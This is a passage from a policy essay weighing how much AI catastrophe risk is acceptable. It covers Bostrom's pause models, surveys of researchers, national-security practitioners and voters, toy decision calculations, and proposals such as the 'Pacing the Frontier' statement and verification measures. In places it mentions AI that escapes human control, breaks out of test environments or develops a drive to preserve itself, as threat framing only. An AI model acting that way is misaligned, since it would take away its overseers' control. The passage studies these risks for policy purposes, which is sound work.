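Bostrom examines what would happen if death rates fell before superintelligence is launched, though several readers complained that he makes superintelligence look like the only escape from ageing. In a scenario with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years if people's yearly risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old. He doesn't estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is.

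The omission raises the limit in the simplest model. If ordinary medicine had a 10% chance of giving 1,400 years of life to people now alive, the limit would fall from 97% to 87%, and at a 50% chance it would fall to 49%. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to go more slowly with AI, but notes that such progress has been slow so far.

Some readers suggested preserving the brains of dying people until doctors can revive them. Anyone who expects this to work would lose less by waiting. Bostrom thinks present methods have a fair chance of preserving people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them.

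Others worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, but the models count every failure as death. If failure instead meant 1,400 years of life as bad as present life is good, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall to 49%.

### Is never building it worse than a moderate risk?

The highest risk limits come from comparing launching now with never launching. Even someone who cares only about future generations can accept a very high risk on this comparison. At a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, humanity would last 1,000 years on average. If superintelligence cut that yearly risk to 0.001%, the average would rise to 100,000 years, so launching immediately would be better than never launching if the launch itself had less than a 99% chance of causing extinction.

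This counts strongly against a permanent ban, because losing for ever the benefits that Amodei cited in his November essay could well be worse than a moderate risk of catastrophe. But many people who want a halt don't want a permanent one. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They want people to take the time to do it properly.

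A temporary halt could become permanent, as Bostrom warns. In his model without discounting, launching at a 50% risk gives people a life expectancy of 700 years, while waiting 9.4 years for 10% safety progress raises it to about 910. If a permanent halt would leave them with 40 years, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of the halt becoming permanent is below about 24%.

The table gives the highest acceptable risk under each set of values, calculated from the models and illustrative inputs above. The middle column assumes the only alternative is never building superintelligence. The last column assumes people can wait while research removes 10% of the risk each year. A dash means the example has no option to wait.

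| What people value | Now or never | Now or later |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive | 97% | 19% |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 15% |
| The same with discounting, and life afterwards is twice as good | 72% | 25% |
| The same with discounting and better life, but extra years lose value | 61% | 18–22%, depending on the starting risk |
| Greater wealth, γ = 1 | 36% | – |
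| Greater wealth, γ = 2 | 5% | – |
| Greater wealth, γ = 2, and half the yearly risk of dying | 29% | – |
| Future generations, without discounting | 99% | 1% |
| Future generations, discounted at 3% a year, and life afterwards is no better | 3% | 0.7% |
| Future generations, discounted at 3% a year, and life afterwards is twice as good | 52% | 12% |
| A rule against imposing a risk of extinction without consent | none without consent | none without consent |

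## What do surveys show about estimates and policy preferences?

Surveys show what people believe and want, whereas the risk limits for different values show what people should accept if they reason consistently. People who see AI as more dangerous tend to want slower development, but the link seems weak. Many people who see a serious risk don't want a slowdown, and many who aren't especially worried still want safety rules.

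To measure how risk estimates relate to policy preferences, a survey must ask the same people about both. Field did this with AI experts, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) did it with a much larger group of researchers. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) asked American practitioners how much risk they expect and how much they would accept. Two other surveys give only indirect evidence. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers for their biggest worry, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports voters' policy choices but no estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

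| Survey | Respondents | Dates | Question about risk | Question about policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 111 AI experts | published 2025 | agreement with statements about AI | when to build AGI |
| AI Impacts | 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | probability of extinction or something similar | best speed of AI progress (675 answers) |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | over 4,000 AI researchers | published 2026 | the one thing that worries them most | not part of this question |
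| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 US national security practitioners | 30 April to 15 July 2026 | probability of a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050 | most risk society should accept for AI leadership |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters | 10–11 June 2026 | more concerned or more excited | safety standards, a ban or no regulation |

### How closely do estimates and policies match?

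Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and about a tenth replied. The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Respondents could choose from four answers on when to build AGI: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. They also rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale.

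The experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated, that future AIs won't have goals of their own and that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. They also tend to want AGI soon. Others see advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. They expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they want more caution.

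One of the strongest correlations in the survey was between when people wanted AGI and how serious they thought the risk was. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated their agreement with the statement about switching AIs off at 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those who would never build AGI averaged 1.8. This is direct evidence that beliefs about risk correlate with beliefs about policy. It doesn't show how much a higher P(doom) changes what people want, because agreement with a statement isn't a probability.

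Experts who play down the risk can still support work on safety. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. The industry professionals were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, but they rejected that complaint about safety work as firmly as the safety researchers did. (There were only about 18 people in the first group and 10 in the second.)

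The least worried respondents also knew least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to seek things like self-preservation. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with such ideas than from disagreement with them. But knowing this term correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry could also come first, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on the subject.

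Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions barely changed after any of them. This is slight evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments, though a five-minute excerpt is a weak test.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives researchers' answers to a more precise question about policy. It asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Of the 675 people who answered:

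- 4.8% said much slower
- 29.9% said somewhat slower
- 26.9% said the current speed
- 22.8% said somewhat faster
- 15.6% said much faster.

The researchers were almost evenly split between wanting slower progress (35%) and faster progress (38%). The instruction about all projects removes Omar's worry that a careless rival would take the lead, so support for slowing down one company or country alone would probably be lower.

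These totals also limit how closely estimates and policy preferences can be linked. Half of the researchers in the survey gave a probability of 5% or more to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. AI Impacts randomly chose who received the question about speed, so roughly half of those 675 people should have given such an estimate too. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress belonged to that half, another 15% of the 675 would still have seen a risk of at least 5% and preferred the current speed or a faster one. If the two answers were unrelated, that share would be about 33%.

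Hope for the benefits of AI probably explains some of this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all the researchers, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

The figures on speed are now three years old. AI Impacts published the results of a 2024 wave as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, under a subtitle describing advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Researchers who now expect AI sooner might want more caution than they did in 2023, or might think it is too late for a slowdown to work.

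People can also agree about a particular danger and disagree about the remedy. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They suggested different ways to reduce it, and some explained why particular measures might do more harm than the problem itself. The sample is small, but the researchers know the subject well, so ignorance is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

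### How much do the answers depend on the question?

The 5% median from the 2023 survey made headlines, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported some researchers' objections to the survey's methods. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher believes. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suspected that junior researchers and people eager to be heard were more likely to respond.

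AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the last of these complaints well. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The survey used four slightly different questions about extinction, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the figure can't have come only from people already worried about the subject.

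That last result also supports Dietterich's other complaint, that most respondents weren't doing a careful risk analysis. If people who have hardly considered the subject give the same answer as everyone else, studying it can't have much effect on the answer. AI Impacts agrees that the figures are rough guesses. The figures are good evidence that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, but not that the risk is 5%.

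O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, avoided suggesting any particular danger. They asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% raised existential risk. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes how the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
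| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Respondents who fear losing control of AI might have worded their answers in ways that put them in a related category. Adding the answers about alignment, advanced AI, safety in general and the loss of human agency would bring the total to at most 12%, still a small minority.

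The 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability, so they don't contradict each other. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about unemployment if she thinks it is nearly certain. Each question also has its own bias. Asking directly about extinction makes people consider something they might otherwise ignore, while asking for a single worry leaves out their other worries. AI Impacts adds that only 4% of the people invited to the London survey responded, compared with 15% for its own.

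O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should focus on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Their result doesn't establish this, because a 1% risk of catastrophe could justify expensive safety rules even if it were nobody's main worry.

The London answers suggest that the kind of danger people fear affects which rules they want. Karanam found that nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use of AI, and notes that this fits recent calls to regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. Pausing frontier development would do little to stop a criminal from misusing an existing model, so a researcher could be very worried about AI and still see no point in a pause.

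Among voters, support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute had people from online panels choose between two policies at a time, then weighted the results to match the population. The ban would have stopped companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
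| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

A survey conducted over two days found that 63% of voters prefer a ban, but also that 66% reject one in favour of something milder. A campaigner could truthfully report either figure. Since both come from the same two days of polling, voters' estimates of the risk can't explain the difference.

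The descriptions of the options probably mattered too, because they made the choice easy even for a voter who had never thought about AI policy. The standards specifically included protection against AI that helps to make biological weapons or escapes human control, while the option without regulation left users responsible for any illegal activity.

In a separate question, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Only 21% had chosen the ban over safety standards. A voter could consistently agree with the statement and reject the ban, because the ban covered every system more powerful than today's, including many that would not be smarter than humans. But it is also easy to agree with a statement without considering the policy's drawbacks when the question offers no alternative.

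This survey asked about general concern, which is a rough substitute for an estimate of risk. Overall, 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% were more excited. Concern was much lower among voters aged 18 to 34 (41%) than among those aged 65 and over (73%). Young voters were also less likely to prefer required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review (50%, compared with 65% of all voters). Even so, 74% of young voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, so at least 33% wanted the switch without being more concerned than excited.

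The pattern is weaker between the parties. Fewer Republicans than Democrats were concerned (52% vs. 61%), but slightly more supported a formal review before release (66% vs. 64%).

### Is the risk higher than people would tolerate?

The national security survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues comes closest to connecting a probability with a decision. They sent 350 invitations through professional networks, and 87% of the 111 respondents had worked for the US government. They acknowledge that such a sample may overrepresent people who already consider AI an important issue.

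When asked for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, 26% of respondents chose 10% or more. The survey's press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that 40% chose 5% or more. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

The survey then asked for the highest risk of catastrophe that society should tolerate for the economic and strategic advantages of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, would accept only a risk below 1%. Another 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept 20% or more. The remaining answers included 24% who were too uncertain to name a limit. Two respondents with the same estimate could therefore disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

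Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 25 put the risk in a higher range than the most they would accept, 9 in the same range, and 22 in a lower one. The report combines the first two groups in its finding that 61% placed the risk at or above their limit.

The press release described this as a majority of national security experts. But those 34 people are 31% of everyone surveyed, and the respondents who gave no definite answer might see the risk differently. The majority also depends on nine people who chose the same range for their estimate of the risk and for the risk they would accept. One of them might think the risk is 1.5% and be willing to accept 4%. Without them, the share falls to 45%, so the report is wrong to state that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their limit.

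(The press release also reported that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate outside human control within ten years. In the report, 33% is the median probability that respondents gave. Their views varied enormously, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%.)

Someone whose risk estimate exceeds the risk she would accept may still support pursuing AI leadership. The first question covered catastrophes from anyone's AI, and 72% of respondents ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries among their top three threats. Suppose a respondent puts the total risk at 8% and would accept a 2% risk to pursue leadership. If she thinks the risk would still be 7% if the United States gave up its lead, pursuing leadership adds one point, which is within her limit. She may even think that American leadership protects people from hostile states, and that giving it up would raise the risk to 10%.

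In their written comments, respondents disagreed about whether to race. Some emphasised winning the competition, while others wanted to move resources towards arms control, even if that meant less capable AI. They agreed much more about specific limits. 96% thought that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 70% would forbid AI to start military action that could escalate a conflict between states. Only 26% put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, so roughly 70% of respondents must have supported the nuclear limit without giving an estimate that high.

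The answers may already be out of date. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that the survey closed just before the attack on Hugging Face. In the press release, Tkeshelashvili said the summer's incidents would certainly have influenced the results.

### What the correlations can't show

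Even a strong correlation between people's risk estimates and the policies they support wouldn't prove that they choose policies because of their estimates. Both could depend on something else, such as how much people trust AI companies. Suppose that, whatever their estimates of the risk, a fifth of people who trust the companies support a pause and four-fifths of people who distrust them do. If high estimates are much more common among the distrustful, people with high estimates will support a pause more often, even though their estimates don't affect their support.

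| | Supporters of a pause among people with high estimates | Supporters of a pause among people with low estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the companies | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| Distrust the companies | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 |
| Everyone | 50 of 70 (71%) | 50 of 130 (38%) |

People with high estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are almost twice as likely to support a pause as people with low estimates. But among people who trust AI companies, support is the same whether their estimates are high or low, and this is also true among people who don't trust them. Political party, age and profession could have effects similar to that of trust. A survey that also measured trust could compare people with the same level of it.

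People may also adjust their estimates to suit a policy they already prefer. An engineer who wants to keep a job at an AI company has a reason to give a low estimate, and a campaigner for a ban has a reason to give a high one. A single survey can't distinguish this from people choosing a policy to suit their estimate. An experiment could, if it gave some respondents evidence that changed their estimates and then checked whether their policy preferences changed too. Field's readings changed beliefs too little to provide this test.

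Funders can influence which questions researchers ask and which answers they emphasise. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported the national security survey, and the press release's claim about a majority suits the institute's position. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had received money from several organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. AI Impacts replies that such funding is easy to get without pleasing anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents, which it says makes the sample more representative. This is a reasonable defence of how it collected the answers, but it doesn't fully address the complaint about framing, because even honest researchers choose questions that reflect what they think is important.

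None of the questions in the first table asks for an estimate of the risk under each policy. The question about the best speed of progress comes closest, because researchers had to compare futures that differ in speed. But their answers don't show how much they think a slowdown would reduce the risk. Someone could choose faster progress for its benefits while believing that it makes catastrophe more likely.

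The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked forecasters to estimate many of the risks under specific scenarios of AI progress. The institute wanted to identify part of the extra risk that rapid progress brings. Such estimates are more useful to a government than a single P(doom), but a scenario of slow progress isn't the same as a pause. During a pause, unused chips and algorithms could accumulate until the ban ended, and a rival could gain by breaking the agreement. Neither would happen if progress were slow because researchers had run out of ideas.

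Ana, Omar and Ruth would all answer 20% in a survey that covered only P(doom), so the results would not show why only Ana supports the two-year pause.

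## Which combinations of beliefs, values and policies are consistent?

Whether a policy fits someone's estimate of baseline risk depends on five other questions: how much a pause would change the risk, how bad a rival's victory would be, whether dangers grow in small steps, whether governments could agree to stop, and whose interests count. The table describes six imaginary people and lists only the answers that determine whether a policy fits each person's estimate.

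| Baseline risk | Deciding beliefs and values | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Governments could agree on a halt and enforce it | A worldwide halt |
| 70% | Governments almost certainly won't agree, and a careful laboratory lowers the risk a little | Build AI while pressing for binding rules |
| 15% | Dangers grow in small steps | Iterative deployment with stopping rules |
| 15% | A rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe | Keep the lead |
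| 3% | Future generations count heavily | Strict regulation |
| 3% | Only people now alive count, and superintelligence would soon prevent nearly all deaths | Faster development |

### How the policies follow

The figures are illustrative, with a good future worth 100 and a catastrophe 0.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 70% and a good future is worth 100, so that continuing is worth 30. If a worldwide halt would cut the risk to 20% but lower the value of a good future to 90, the halt is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, a gain of 42 points. A campaign for the halt gains 21 points in expectation if it has a 50% chance of success, but only about 1.3 if it has a 3% chance. Working at a careful laboratory lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, and pressing for binding rules has a 20% chance of lowering it by 10. Together these gain 4 points in expectation. Campaigning is therefore the better choice for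 someone who thinks a halt is feasible, while laboratory work and pressing for rules are better for someone who thinks it is hopeless.

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 15% and expects dangers to grow in small steps can rely on a rule that stops development after a serious accident. Suppose a good future is worth 100, and the rule cuts the risk to 5% but gives up 1% of that value. Iterative deployment is then worth 0.95 × 99 ≈ 94 with the rule and 85 without it. Adding a two-year pause now might remove a third of the remaining risk but give up another 3% of the good future, lowering the value to about 93. If the same person came to expect a sudden jump in danger, the rule might cut the risk only to 13.5%. The pause would then be worth adding because it would raise the value from about 86 to 87.

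Another person also puts the risk of catastrophe at 15%, whichever country builds the AI, but thinks a pause would cut the risk from her own country's AI to 5%. She thinks a rival's victory would be 90% as bad as a catastrophe, and gives the rival a 10% chance of winning if her country keeps its lead and a 40% chance if it pauses alone. Counting a catastrophe as a loss of 1, the formula for weighing misalignment against a rival's victory gives an expected loss of 0.23 from keeping the lead and 0.40 from pausing.

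The two people at 3% disagree about the losses from delay. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives a yearly rate for each of them. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. The table adds these losses to the risk from AI, in percentage points.

| Policy | Risk from AI | Total loss if the long-run future counts | Total loss if only people now alive count |
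|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence a year sooner | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.75 |
| Present course | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Strict regulation, two years' delay | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Halt of ten years | 1.2 | 2.2 | 8.7 |

Strict regulation is best for the long-run future, while people alive today benefit most from faster development. Bostrom's model used a death rate of 2.5% a year. Carlsmith considers that rate much too high, but it would only strengthen the case for speed.

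The last column counts a death before launch as equal to a death in the catastrophe, because in both cases someone loses a very long life. Its results therefore depend on the assumption about medicine. If superintelligence would prevent only half of deaths, a year's delay would add 0.375 points to the loss. Strict regulation would then be the best policy for people now alive too, with a total loss of 2.55.

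### Changing one belief at a time

The person at 70% who builds because she gives a treaty a 3% chance should change her mind if that chance rises above about 9.5%, since 0.095 × 42 ≈ 4. The *AI 2040* team's estimate for a verified international slowdown, 3–15%, includes values on both sides of that threshold, and the chance that any one campaign brings the slowdown about must be lower. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argued in June 2026 that geopolitics was undermining even a verified slowdown limited to the few actors who can build the most capable systems. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Kokotajlo became substantially more optimistic after AI company employees published their July statement on pacing.

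She should also stop building, and press for rules from outside instead, if her laboratory speeds up the race so much that it adds a percentage point of risk rather than removing two. But as long as each policy changes the risk in the same proportion as before, building and pressing for rules would still beat campaigning for a halt, whether her P(doom) were 15% or 95%.

For the person who wants to keep the lead, the level of risk does matter.

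| Change to her beliefs | Expected loss from keeping the lead | Expected loss from pausing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.40 | Keep the lead |
| A rival's victory is only 20% as bad as a catastrophe | 0.17 | 0.16 | Pause |
| Pausing raises the rival's chance only to 15% | 0.23 | 0.18 | Pause |
| The rival would pause too, with the same benefit | 0.23 | 0.14 | Pause together |
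| Each country's AI carries a 5% risk | 0.14 | 0.37 | Keep the lead |
| Each country's AI carries a 50% risk | 0.55 | 0.48 | Pause |

In the last two rows, pausing still removes two-thirds of the risk from her own country's AI. The verdict reverses at a risk of about 40%. A much smaller change in her beliefs about the rival would also reverse it. One reason to change them is that an American slowdown would leave China less to copy, as the AI Futures Project notes.

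### Combinations that need another premise

Whether a high risk of catastrophe justifies racing depends on what the rival will do. In an example from Carlsmith, the chance of extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, one's own country should rush too, because getting there first lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

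*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a forum post, argues that no rational actor can choose to pause, however dangerous superintelligence may be. The argument rests partly on the premise that nobody could verify a rival's compliance, but better inspection technology could make that premise false.

"The risk is low, so we need no regulation" leaves out how much regulation would reduce the risk and what harm it would do. If a rule is supposed to halve a 2% risk, someone who rejects it must doubt that it would, think it would sacrifice more than about 1% of what is at stake, or think its side effects would be about as bad as the danger it removes. Carlsmith makes a similar demand of people who admit that humanity needs a slowdown to survive in some realistic futures, but oppose one anyway. For those futures, he writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". They can answer that a slowdown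 would do more harm in other futures, but they have to argue for that.

Whether a 10% risk of catastrophe justifies a pause depends on how much the pause would reduce that risk. Carlsmith supports restraint, but he criticises advocates who would pause at a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast safety research reduces it. If research removes a twentieth of the risk each year, a one-year pause cuts a 70% risk by 3.5 percentage points but a 1% risk by only 0.05 points, which is less than the 0.1 points that other dangers add in his example. For the same reason, he objects to requiring something like a formal proof of safety before development can resume.

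### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

People who reject each other's conclusions can still support some of the same measures. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) calls for the tools to slow AI development if necessary, and now has 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort because companies may be close to automating AI research, and capabilities could then advance faster than people can learn to understand or control them.

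They signed for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks having no plan for one would be negligent, as Mowshowitz reports. Another OpenAI signatory opposes stopping altogether. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

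Constitutional lawyers call this kind of consensus an incompletely theorized agreement, when people agree on a measure without agreeing on the principles behind it. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends such agreements to AI policy communities with different priorities.

Such an agreement can hide a disagreement that matters later. Soares thinks the statement is progress but that it plays down the danger. He says a reader may take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while a signatory means machines that could replace humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz prefers that wording too, but thinks the word "stop" would have lost the statement many signatures. He is probably right, so the signatories may well split when someone proposes using the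 tools. By one count in late July, only about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

### Why the ability to pause is worth having

Building the ability to pause has option value even for someone who thinks a pause now would be a mistake, because it keeps the choice open until people know more.

Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that the risk is 3% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, so the baseline risk is 7.7%. A halt would cut the lower risk to 1% and the higher one to 10%, but would lose a tenth of the good future.

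- Never halting is worth 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 50 = 92.3.
- Halting now is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 90) ≈ 88.3.
- Halting only if evidence reveals the higher risk is worth 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 81 = 95.4.

If having the tools for a halt means losing 0.1 points, it still brings a net gain of 3 points to someone who would vote against halting today. The gain would be about 1.5 points if governments had only an even chance of getting the evidence in time and acting on it. If they had no chance, having the tools would be a net loss of 0.1 points.

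Scher and colleagues doubt that the evidence would come in time, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities. They want conservative limits now. But they recognise that governments aren't yet willing to halt, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement.

The option can also expire. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse. One is the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Another is progress in algorithms, which cuts the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of somewhere between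 3 and 60 each year. Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance.

### The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the July statement's argument in a report. It found evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but thought the effect on capabilities and the danger were much less clear. METR's November finding of faster improvement at Anthropic has since strengthened the case that automation speeds up progress. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of IFP's report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

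They therefore looked for measures that would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out to be harmless. Each measure also had to target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm. It could not slow the use of existing AI, put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that somebody was likely to misuse.

| Area | Recommendations | Example |
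|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Require companies to report incidents and protect whistleblowers |
| Government expertise | 3 | Give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, at least $84 million a year |
| Risk management | 1 | Draft thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated research |
| Verification | 6 | Build a data centre whose use outsiders can check |
| Resilience | 2 | Spend $80 million a year on early warning of new pathogens |
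| The American lead | 7 | Close gaps in controls on chip exports |
| International cooperation | 2 | Draft shared guidelines with China |

The verification proposals most directly address doubts about a treaty. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on ways to check how a rival uses its AI chips. IFP suggests a competition in which teams receive small computing clusters, make mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team cheated.

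Most of these measures would be useful to all six people in the first table. For example, a halt needs verification, and iterative deployment needs incident reports. Even someone determined to stay ahead would benefit from being able to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project (2025)* says the United States should prevent autocracies from using AI to dominate the world, but advises the leaders of any government project to be ready to give up speed if they find that moving fast can't be safe.

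The person who wants faster development also has a reason to agree to a modest speed limit, because it could prevent harsher restrictions later. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects frightened politicians to resort to blunt measures, such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models, if nobody has prepared better ones.

The seven recommendations about the American lead are harder to agree on. IFP thinks these measures could extend the lead from about eight months to more than two years in the best case, giving the United States more time and a stronger negotiating position. Someone who favours a treaty could reply that tighter export controls would make China less willing to sign one. China already calls pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Two of the seven would also make it easier to power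 and build data centres, which would add to the overhang if a pause came later.

Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a halt, but his proposals overlap heavily with IFP's. Barnett and IFP both want governments to track chips, fund verification, monitor companies' progress in automating research, and talk to China. The two groups have very different views of a halt, so their agreement on these preparations is good evidence that the case for them doesn't depend on a particular P(doom).

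### When preparation does harm

Preparation can replace action. Four months after the July statement, Leicht wrote that no one knew what pacing would mean in practice. IFP wants the government to draft guidelines but doesn't ask it to commit to following them, so politicians could take credit for guidelines that nobody uses.

If politicians treated preparation as enough, and the chance of a halt fell from 50% to 40%, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 70% and thinks a halt is feasible would lose 4.2 points in expectation, which is a serious loss. But better verification could also raise the chance of a halt, since governments are more likely to sign an agreement they can check. Legislators could reduce the danger of endless preparation by deciding in advance which test result would trigger a slowdown.

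A government that can see what every large data centre is doing could also abuse that power to keep the best AI for itself. Carlsmith, who supports building "the brakes", worries most about concentrated power. National regulators don't worry him much, because they could approve AI development without developing AI themselves, just as an aviation authority certifies aircraft without building any. But there is no neutral authority between countries, so the power to approve AI development could end up with whoever controls the most capable AI.

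The longer governments want to be able to pause AI development, the more power they need. Chips are easier to find than secret research on algorithms, and Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out such research would be "extremely scary". Without that surveillance, a pause would gradually become less effective. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Carlsmith expects that controls on computing power alone could still prevent anyone from building a world-ending AI for at least a few years. A government could therefore prepare for a pause of that length without setting up surveillance of researchers, though a halt lasting decades would probably require it.
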